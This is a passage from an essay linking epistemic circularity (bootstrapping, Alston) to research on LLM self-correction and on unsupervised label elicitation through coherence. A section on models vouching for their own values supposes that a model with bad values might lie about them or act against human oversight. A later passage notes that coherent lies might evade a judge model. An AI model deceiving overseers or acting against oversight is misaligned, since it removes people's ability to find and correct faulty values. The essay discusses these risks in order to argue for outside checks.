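It is harder to say which step goes wrong. Suppose the gauge is reliable, so Roxanne learns from reading it that the tank is full. She can also see that it reads "full", and it follows that the reading is correct. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, shows that the problem does not come from generalising from many days to all days. If Roxanne knew beforehand that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could deduce from one "success" that it was always right.

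Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping, and in 2002 Stewart Cohen called its product "easy knowledge". In one of Cohen's examples, someone sees a table that looks red and believes that it is red. It follows that the table is not white and lit by red light, but looking at the table could not rule that out. Cohen traced the problem to theories on which a source can justify beliefs before we have any reason to think it reliable. Requiring such a reason first would stop Roxanne at the first step, because she could not learn from the gauge that the tank was full. But the reason would have to come from another source, and we would need a reason to think that source reliable too. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory strict enough to block bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

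Titelbaum proposes a narrower rule, that nobody can gain support for a claim from a "no-lose investigation". An investigation is no-lose if three things are true at the start:

1. The investigator does not yet have justification for the claim.
2. She knows that she will not end up with justification for its denial.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up with justification for it.

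In Titelbaum's example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing made-up ones if it is false. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so he learns nothing about the rumour, even if every story is true.

Jonathan Weisberg (2010) places the fault in the structure of the argument. His "No Feedback" principle is, roughly, that we cannot use conclusions drawn from some evidence to support a further claim that the original evidence did not support. Roxanne's original evidence is a list of needle positions. If she doesn't know how far the car has gone or whether anyone has refilled it, that list gives her no reason to think the gauge is reliable.

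### Sources that nothing else can check

Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but she has to trust her eyes to read it. William Alston argued in the 1980s that we can't show our basic sources of belief to be reliable without relying on them. To show that perception is reliable, we would have to compare what we perceive with the facts, and we learn those facts by perception. Memory and reasoning raise the same difficulty. Alston called arguments that rely on the source they defend epistemically circular. Their conclusion is not among their premises, but anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on the source.

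Alston thought the arguments could still have value. If perception is in fact reliable, our perceptual beliefs are justified and can support the conclusion that it is reliable. But a fortune-teller can make an argument of the same form for a crystal ball, checking each vision against other visions. The two arguments differ in whether their source is reliable, which neither establishes.

Externalists reply that a source can give us knowledge even if no one has certified it. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* describes a basic version of this view, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a highly reliable process and the believer has no evidence that undermines it. A child who has never wondered whether her eyes work can know that it is raining, and Roxanne likewise knows how much fuel she has. Löb's theorem left a similar gap between deserving trust and proving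 it. If the externalists are right, a system can have knowledge that it cannot certify, so the fourth premise of the argument in the first section fails for knowledge too.

Vogel meant the fuel gauge example as an objection to this view, which seems to let Roxanne confirm that the gauge is reliable just by reading it. One reply is to deny that we are justified in believing everything that follows from our justified beliefs. Titelbaum describes a theory on which Roxanne's reading only rules out other fuel levels. When she asks whether the gauge is reliable, she has to consider cases in which the reading and the tank don't match, and the reading can't rule those out. This reply has a serious drawback, since we rely on deduction all the time to extend our knowledge. But it allows an externalist to hold that Roxanne learns her fuel level from the gauge without claiming that she also learns from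 it that the gauge is reliable.

### Checks that can fail

Roxanne could do better even without a dipstick. If the gauge reads half full on Monday and three quarters full on Tuesday, after she has driven 200 miles without refueling, the gauge is faulty. She needs only its readings and the knowledge that driving uses fuel to work this out. A gauge stuck on "full" would fail this test within a few days, but one that always read slightly too high would pass, so the test detects only some faults.

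Like the digit check on 17 × 24, recalculating by another route can expose an error without outside help. Subtracting 3 × 24 from 20 × 24 gives 480 − 72 = 408, which conflicts with the earlier answer of 418.

How strongly passing a self-check supports an answer depends on how often wrong answers also pass. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and its right answers always pass. If only one in ten wrong answers passes, an answer that passes has about a 98% chance of being right. If nine in ten pass, because the same misreading affects both the answer and the check, the chance is only about 82%. If every wrong answer passes, the chance stays at 80%, and the check provides no evidence that the answer is right, as in Roxanne's case.

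Zhang (2026) records a case of this last kind in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* A small model, OLMo-3-7B, answered the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and then had to decide whether to keep or change each answer. None of its 1,301 readable answers changed, although 768 were wrong. The model explicitly chose to keep 869 of the 1,301. For the other 432 it made no clear decision, and the experiment's rules kept the answer by default.

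### Revising an answer without feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reconsiders its own answer without tools, correct labels or comments from anyone else. The best-known early result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues. GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 correct answers to 183 after one round of revision.

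Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out what these totals imply. Nine answers were wrong at first, so GPT-4 fixed between zero and nine of them and spoiled between eight and seventeen right ones. Huang and colleagues also had the model revise only the answers that an answer key marked wrong, which raised the score to 195. Because this procedure left right answers alone, the model must have fixed exactly four wrong ones. GPT-4 could therefore fix some of its mistakes when told which answers were wrong, but a model revising alone does not have that information.

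A survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which models corrected their own mistakes on general tasks by prompting themselves for feedback. Self-correction worked when reliable feedback came from outside, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on tasks unusually suited to it, such as those whose answers can be checked part by part.

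### When revision pays

Whether revision helps depends partly on how good the first answers are. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, then revises its answers, fixing 20% of the wrong ones and spoiling 6% of the right ones. It gains 40 right answers and loses 48, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%, even though it is more than three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

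In general, if a is the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)f − as.

Revision raises accuracy only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's starting accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and s is the share of right answers it spoils. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, propose this as a rule for deciding whether to revise. In the example, f is 20% and s is 6%, so f/s is about 3.3. A model that started at 70% accuracy would gain 1.8 points, but one that started at 80% would lose accuracy, because the ratio would have to exceed 4. At 95% the ratio would have to exceed 19. Reitich points out that a model that accurate cannot gain from revision if it spoils more than one right answer in nineteen, even if it fixes every wrong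 one.

If the two rates stay the same in every round, repeated revision moves accuracy towards f/(f + s), which is about 77% in the example. Accuracy therefore falls for a model that starts at 80% and rises for one that starts at 50%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* gives a formula of this kind for accuracy after any number of rounds, and reports that predictions based on a single round closely match measured results. The rates may not stay the same, however, because errors that survive one round may be harder to fix in the next.

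Two of Zhang's results show how much the starting point matters. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Ratio of these two rates | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Ratio needed to break even | 0.2 | 8.4 |
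| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it still lost accuracy because so many of its first answers were right. The smaller model's gain is less impressive than it looks. Meta, which developed it, reported that it scored about 84% on GSM8K when it reasoned step by step, so its first answers here were unusually poor and left a lot of room for improvement.

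Liu and Meng tested models on mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. When the models revised their answers, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, o4-mini stayed level and GPT-5 lost accuracy. The models that did not lose accuracy all changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. Asking GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it cut this rate from 2% to zero, and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of only 0.2. A model that never changed its answers would also have a rate of zero, and Liu and Meng conclude that real improvement requires correcting a larger share of wrong answers, which probably has to come from training.

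The same arithmetic applies when the second opinion comes from outside, and input from a worse reasoner can do more damage than a model's review of its own answers. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 another small model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and asked it to solve the problems again. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. The other model, Mistral, improved from 34.6% to 85.2% when given Llama's solutions.

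A model cannot apply the rule unaided, because all three quantities depend on which answers were right. Someone with an answer key has to measure them on a sample of similar questions. Without these measurements, the model cannot certify that revising helps, though it will still gain from revising if its rates are good enough.

### Why results differ between tasks

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of self-correction on CorrectBench, a benchmark with about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across several models on four of these datasets: GPQA, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and CS-QA (common sense).

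| Method | Outside tools | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | CS-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | No | 18.6 | 86.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no revision | No | 16.5 | 92.0 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| Self-Refine (critique, then revise) | No | 40.7 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| CoVe (write and answer checking questions) | No | 37.4 | 92.2 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| Reflexion without tools | No | 19.3 | 67.6 | 65.0 | 63.9 |
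| Reflexion with tools | Yes | 26.9 | 89.9 | 81.4 | 82.2 |

Comparing Self-Refine and CoVe with ordinary answers overstates their benefit, so they may not contradict the negative result of 2023 as they seem to. On GSM8K, they did no better than a single attempt with step-by-step reasoning, so extra reasoning may explain the whole gain. On GPQA, ordinary answers scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the large gain may come from repairing unusable answers rather than noticing mistakes. The gains on MATH are harder to attribute to other causes, though with 100 questions a difference of a few points could be chance. Reflexion, designed for use with outside tools, did much worse without them. DeepSeek-V3, which has learned habits of verification from a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most of the tests.

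Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they expected a second look to help. In one, SAT, the model must find a truth-table row that makes a logical formula true, which is much harder than checking a given row. Revision removed about 66% of errors on this task, averaged over five models. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

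The pattern was very different on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Haiku's score rose from 11% to 13.5%, but it kept very few of its original right answers. It changed its answers from wrong to right on 11% of the questions and from right to wrong on 8.5%, which looks more like guessing again than correction. Across about 23 kinds of reasoning task in another benchmark, the average gain from revision correlated at 0.65 with how easy the answers were to verify. Two language models rated how easy they were to verify, so the figure is only indicative.

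Zhang's results for 29 open-weight models fit this pattern only loosely. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, where a model can redo the calculation, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from facts about correlation. Zhang did not use the same prompts and settings for every model, which may explain some of the differences between tests.

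Even the request to revise can affect the result. People tend to ask "are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, so a model trained on human text may respond as though someone had found one. Zhang gave eleven models five instructions to reconsider the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least, and more forceful requests to switch spoiled more additional answers than they fixed. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models wavered between answers to simple factual questions and were biased by the prompt. On more complex tasks, the models made errors resembling human cognitive biases. Repeating the original question or fine-tuning on a few examples reduced these problems.

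A model could also revise only when revision looks likely to help. Zhang trained a simple program to make this choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, however, the program left accuracy at 56.1%, when revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the records do not establish that the test data were fully separate from the data used to build the program. The program also learned from correct labels, so it relied on earlier outside input. Confidence also helps little with errors that recur in every sample, which Tan, Sun and colleagues study in *Too Consistent to Detect*.

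### The same error under another name

A model may leave a mistake in place because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. The question and the wording of the error were identical in both cases.

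Tsui tested 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. A model's "blind spot" is the relative drop in its recovery rate when errors appear in its own text instead of the user's. The average blind spot was 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovered from 60 of 100 errors attributed to the user would recover from only about 21 of the same errors in its own text. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a blind spot, of 41.4%.

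Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The word is fresh input, but it contains no information about the mistake, so these models already had what they needed to correct many of the errors. However, every test item contained an error, so a model that became more likely to change any answer after "Wait", right or wrong, would do well on this test but might spoil many right answers in ordinary use. We therefore can't use the test to estimate s or to tell whether adding "Wait" would help overall.

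Most of the errors also came from Tsui or another model, not the model being tested, and were often simple slips in easy problems. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The blind spot is real, but removing it would leave most natural errors uncorrected. Models may miss the rest because they lack the necessary knowledge or still have the misunderstanding that produced the error.

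Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, varied the label on an error more systematically. They placed a wrong claim in a model's private reasoning and asked the model to review its work. In other trials, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model explicitly reject the claim significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected a wrong arithmetic claim that appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected it in 87% of trials when it also appeared as a memory entry.

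Each condition had only 30 trials, and explicitly rejecting a wrong claim does not necessarily lead to a better answer, since the models often ignored the claim and reached the right result without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues therefore present relabelling as a way to expose errors, not to raise accuracy. Exposing errors could still matter when an agent passes its reasoning to other programs, because a silent correction leaves the false claim in the record.

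### Models trained to correct themselves

Tsui traced the blind spot to the examples used for fine-tuning. People usually publish finished answers, so most collections of examples for ordinary chatbots contain hardly any passages in which a writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. Collections generated by reasoning models are full of them. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of correction reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

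Reinforcement learning may teach self-correction better than copying examples does. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes S²R, a 2025 method that trains a model to verify and then correct its answers, and it credits reinforcement learning with making self-correction usable. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to improve its second attempt at problems from MATH. Before training, revision lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, revision raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of the change in revision's effect came from the model spoiling fewer right answers. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of all problems, down from 15.8%, and a wrong answer to a right one on 5.8%, up from 4.6%.

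The rewards in that experiment depended on correct answers, so the model needed outside input to acquire the skill, though not to use it on new problems. These results count against the claim that a system cannot improve its answers without fresh input, but they don't show whether a system that never had an answer key could do the same.

### Vouching for one's own values

A problem like Roxanne's appears in the argument that AI systems need outside checks on their values. A model has to use its own values to judge whether they are good. Its approval is weak evidence, because a model with bad values may also approve of them sincerely, or it may lie. The philosopher Thomas Reid made the same point about people in the eighteenth century, when he called it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by taking his word for it.

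Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes a version of this argument. It acknowledges that training is imperfect and that a given version of Claude could have mistaken views or harmful values, perhaps without knowing it. People therefore need to be able to find and correct such faults.

Of the four claims, this argument relies only on a modest form of the one about certifying. It assumes that a model's approval of its own values would look much the same whether those values were good or bad. It does not imply that the values are bad or incoherent, or that the model cannot make them more coherent by reflecting on them. It also does not depend on the incompleteness theorems, since nobody is asking for a formal proof that the values are good.

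A model's report about its own values provides some evidence about them, but how much depends on what it reports. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has bad values, and that a model with bad values would admit to them one time in five, while a model with good values never would. If the model reports no problem, the chance of bad values falls only to about 8%, whereas an admission would show that its values are bad. A model can also compare the values it states with records of what it has done, which could reveal a mismatch. But a match wouldn't show that its values are good, because a model with harmful values could describe them accurately.

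Alston's point also applies to people, since they use their own values to judge their values. But they can still check a model, because an outside checker doesn't have to be proven reliable, only likely to notice faults that the model would miss. Developers can also test whether a model behaves as they intended, which is easier than judging whether their intentions were good. Outside checks are weakest for moral mistakes that the model has learned from human text and that its human reviewers share.

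The constitution also considers a model that is confident, and perhaps right, that it would be good to act against human oversight. People do not have the model's evidence, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that they can reasonably trust on the evidence they have. This version of the argument applies even to a model that knows its values are good but cannot show this to anyone else.

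## Training a model on labels chosen for their coherence

Outside checks on a model help only if the people making them can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, training the model on their labels teaches it their mistakes. A developer could instead have the model label the questions itself, then train it on the set of labels that fits together best.

Collin Burns and three co-authors tried an early version of this idea in 2022. They took statements in contradictory pairs, recorded a language model's activations for each statement, and searched for a pattern that gave the two members of every pair confident and opposite scores. They hoped the pattern would track truth, because a statement and its denial can't both be true. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and others showed that it could instead track something like the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. The character agrees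 with only one statement in each pair, so agreement with the character satisfies the rule as well as truth does. Different patterns can therefore satisfy the rule, just as 60/40, 40/60 and 50/50 all removed the fault in the 60/60 forecast.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, narrow the choice with a second requirement, that each label should be predictable from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with a base model and a list of claims without labels, such as "17 × 24 = 418". It then searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest score:

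score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To calculate mutual predictability, the program hides one label, puts the other claims and their labels in the prompt, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the results. A label the model gives a probability of 100% adds 0, and one it gives 50% adds about −0.69. The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

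Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The labels false, true, false, true follow a single idea of harmlessness, so any three of them help to predict the fourth. The labels false, true, true, false also contain no contradiction, but the first two poorly predict the last two. A third set, true, false, true, false, reverses every label in the first and is just as regular. It gets a lower score because of what the model has learned about how people use the word "harmless". Burns's method had no such knowledge to rely on, so it could find a pattern that split statements into two groups without showing which group was true.

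Predictability is not enough, because if every claim is labeled "true", each label is easy to predict from the rest. The researchers therefore supply a simple rule for spotting contradictions. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be true, and in comparisons, A cannot be better than B while B is better than A.

A list of 2,560 claims has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM searches among them step by step:

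1. Label eight randomly chosen claims at random.
2. Pick another claim, usually one with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare all the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
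5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Claims that already have a label can come up again.

The random labels in step 1 are useful because they show the model what kind of task it faces. The model did little better than chance when it started with no labels.

Step 3 lets the search correct its early mistakes. Suppose "17 × 24 = 418" already has the label "true", and the model now labels "17 × 24 = 408" as true. The program compares three sets of labels, in which only 418 is true, only 408 is true, or neither is. If 408 fits better with the other labels, the program changes the old label to "false". Wen and colleagues found that many contradictions survived without this step. One likely reason is that each contradiction lowers the score only slightly. With α at its starting value of 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score about as much as a drop from 90% to 86% in the probability of a single label.

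Step 4 comes from a standard technique called simulated annealing. At first T is 10, so the search keeps about 61% of the changes that lower the score by 5. After 1,000 repetitions it keeps about 2%. Keeping more of these changes early on helps the search leave sets of labels that score higher than similar sets but far below the best. On average, ICM needed only two to four repetitions per claim. The developer can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

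### How good the labels are

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks, using Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the first, the models judged whether worked solutions to GSM8K problems were correct. In the second, they judged suggested answers to questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. In the third, they judged which of two chatbot responses from Alpaca was more helpful and harmless. In the fourth, they judged which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's.

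Without any examples, the models' accuracy was about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. The table shows their percentage accuracy on new questions after training or prompting with labels from different sources. For Burns's method, it gives the accuracy of the pattern the method finds in the activations.

| Task | Burns's method | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels |
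|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 | – |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 | – |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.2 | – | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | – | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 | – |

ICM's labels were almost as useful as the correct ones. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of this result, so they removed the correct labels from the data files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with different code on a different model.

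The result on author gender is the clearest case of a model outperforming the people who could have labeled its training data. Five people who tried the task were right 60% of the time on a sample of the test questions, and only 53.8% of the time on the examples meant for training. A model trained on their labels could hardly have reached 80%. The gain over human labels on Alpaca is less impressive, because each training label came from one crowdworker, while the test counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of four people. ICM therefore predicted the view of a small group better than noisy individual judgments did.

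The GSM8K and TruthfulQA answers might have been in the models' original training data. Wen and colleagues reply that models with memorised answers would not have started so close to chance. ICM itself weakens this reply, because it shows that a base model can score near chance even when a better prompt would let it answer many more questions correctly. Their stronger evidence is that their largest experiment used private data that was certainly not in the model's original training data.

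In that experiment, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant from the Claude 4 Sonnet base model. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, using a version of ICM that relies on fine-tuning instead of long prompts. They trained a reward model, a program that scores answers, on these labels and used its scores for reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model built from the kind of human labels Anthropic uses in its products. The two assistants scored equally well on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't measure what users would prefer.

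Direct tests of the reward models were less favourable to ICM. When each was trained on 5,000 examples, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model that used human labels was more accurate on average than the one that used ICM labels. It reached 66% on two difficult sets of questions, where most of the other models were close to guessing. The human labels evidently supplied something there that ICM could not draw out of the base model. When only 512 human labels were available, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs did better by 6 percentage points.

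In another experiment, Wen and colleagues took a set of correct labels and randomly changed some until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models learned less from these labels than from ICM's, presumably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the mistakes are also correlated, and the same model would have trouble finding them later.

### Coherence as a joint probability

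Nobody supplied the labels, and Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the accuracy was already in the base model and that ICM and several similar methods extract it. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. With the questions taken in any order, this probability is the product of the probability of the first answer, the probability of the second given the first, the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. The order makes no difference for an ideal reasoner, and Qiu and colleagues assume that it makes little difference for a language model. Of the five kinds of coherence in the first section, this is closest to mutual support.

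Their example has two questions, about which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on French fries. The table gives the probability of each combination, with very small values rounded to zero.

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

A model that answers each question separately will not choose mayonnaise, because mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 on either burgers or fries, while mustard has 0.35 on burgers and ketchup has 0.35 on fries. But mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a joint probability of only 0.175 (a base-2 logarithm of −2.51), while mayonnaise on both has 0.3 (−1.74). Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent set of answers. It is also the shortest to describe, since a code based on these probabilities needs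 about 1.74 bits for it and 2.51 for mustard with ketchup.

The example also shows that the most coherent answers need not maximise accuracy, which Qiu and colleagues measure as the share of questions answered correctly. If the table is right about people's habits, answering "mayonnaise" twice gets 30% of questions right on average, while the less coherent pair, "mustard" and "ketchup", gets 35%. The coherent answers have a better chance of both being right, 30% against 17.5%.

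ICM's score differs from this definition because it predicts each label from all the others, not only from the earlier ones. For long lists of loosely related questions, the two usually agree, because a few more labels hardly change a prediction already based on hundreds. For short lists, they can differ greatly. Suppose that only 2% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and that the other 98% are split equally among four combinations without mayonnaise. Each of the two mayonnaise answers would predict the other perfectly, so the pair would have the highest possible mutual predictability despite being the least likely of the five. This is a numerical example of the isolation objection. The joint probability avoids the problem because it also includes the probability of the first answer on its own.

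Qiu and colleagues search for coherent sets of answers using Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique. The program picks a question, discards its answer, samples a new one given all the other current answers, and repeats. In the long run it spends most of its time on sets with high joint probability.

Some researchers have proposed supervising AI through debate between copies of a model. This is the special case with two questions, "why is this claim correct?" and "why is it incorrect?". Each side rewrites its argument in light of the other's, just as Gibbs sampling replaces one answer in light of the rest. For this to work, the debaters must take turns. The pseudocode in the paper has both sides revise at once, each replying to the other's previous argument, so the pair may never settle. In the sauce example, a model that began with mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup on fries would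 switch to ketchup on burgers and mayonnaise on fries, which clash too. Even when the debaters do take turns, the result is only a pair of arguments that anticipate each other well, and somebody still has to decide which side is right.

### What the theory guarantees

Suppose a developer has correct answers to N questions and wants to use them to choose answers to many more. Many sets of answers match the N known ones but differ on the rest. A standard remedy is to prefer sets with short descriptions. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for how far a set's accuracy on all the questions can differ from its accuracy on the N known ones. With 1,000 known answers and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 32 percentage points if the set takes 100 bits to describe, and at most 11 points if it takes 10 bits. A coherent set of answers has a shorter description, so it is less likely to fit the known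 answers by luck.

The length of a description depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues' main result, Theorem 5.5, gives a minimum accuracy that the chosen answers will reach with high probability. This minimum is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produced the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best approximation of that process anyone has, because it learned from the largest available sample of it.

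The researchers note that the theorem concerns only the minimum accuracy guaranteed in very unlucky cases. A method with the best guarantee can still do worse than others in ordinary cases, and the guarantee may be far below the accuracy the method achieves. They have not compared coherence with other ways of preferring simple answers, so they do not claim that it works better in practice.

The theorem also does not directly cover ICM, because it applies to a procedure that rewards agreement with N known answers, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the base model already reflects the examples it learned from, so maximising coherence alone gives roughly the same result if the number of new questions is right. They call this a conjecture and support it with an informal argument. For the method to succeed, they say, the true answers must be more coherent, as measured by the model,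 than a typical set of answers sampled from it. Otherwise, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that the condition can hold even for a model that does not understand the answers. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics, and also wrote wrong but convincing ones on request. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the wrong solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one separately. The researchers then measured how much more probable the solutions in a group became when the judge had the others in its prompt. The increase was larger for the honest solutions. Related truths seem to help predict one another more than related lies do. But GPT-5 wrote these lies on request, and someone who set out to keep a false story consistent might avoid detection.

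A second experiment tested whether optimising coherence improves a model's answers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters answered 100 GSM8K problems. In each of 40 rounds, the program put a random quarter of the current answers in the prompt as examples, and the model answered the other problems again. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% by the last round. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying those rounds requires an answer key.

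In a later set of runs with the same design, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 44.9% by the last round. It also rose from 30.5% to 38.1% on 200 problems that never appeared in the prompts, so the improvement extended beyond the answers being optimised. Meta reports a score of 44.4% for the same model under its own test conditions. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the similar scores suggest that the procedure mostly recovered an ability the model already had but did not show with the original prompt.

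### When the labels track something else

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. ICM was given only the question of which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing.

Labels that followed the secret rule would have been coherent, since a reader who saw a few dozen of them could spot the pattern. But labels based on ordinary standards for poetry would have been coherent too, and nothing the model had learned suggested labeling poems by whether they mention the sun. The model could easily have applied that rule, but it needed one sentence of outside input stating it, and could not have worked it out by reflecting on the poems.

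Coherence can also favour a uniform style over a suitable one. Qiu and colleagues ran over 2,000 rounds of Gibbs sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to twelve questions about science and four from people in distress. The science answers gradually took on the style of the answers to people in distress. An answer about photosynthesis began to include phrases such as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose the set-up that showed this effect most clearly, and two others gave less consistent results.

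These cases are unusual, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that ordinary uses would raise similar problems. In the usual tests, truth is the most noticeable difference between the claims, the training claims are split evenly between true and false, and every claim has a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack each of these features, and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models.

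They did not test ICM itself. The closest method they tested was repeated prompting, in which the model labels the claims, then labels them again with some of those labels as examples. They report that Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found its labels about as accurate as ICM's, with much less computation. If so, ICM's elaborate search may matter less than predicting labels from other labels, and the two methods may well share weaknesses.

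Labels chosen for their coherence can follow a noticeable feature other than truth. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence to GSM8K problems saying that a professor had given a certain answer, which was right or wrong at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense of the verbs usually changed it by less than 2. The damage therefore seems to depend on how much a feature stands out to the model. The researchers also used a prompt asking whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct. With almost every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than whether they were true.

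**Unbalanced data.** In another test, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from sequences that installed malicious software. Canavan and colleagues scored them by how often they ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in real use, no label-free method scored above 0.75. The only method that did had learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model and 0.67 with the smaller one. But when every GSM8K solution in the training set was wrong, Burns's method did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

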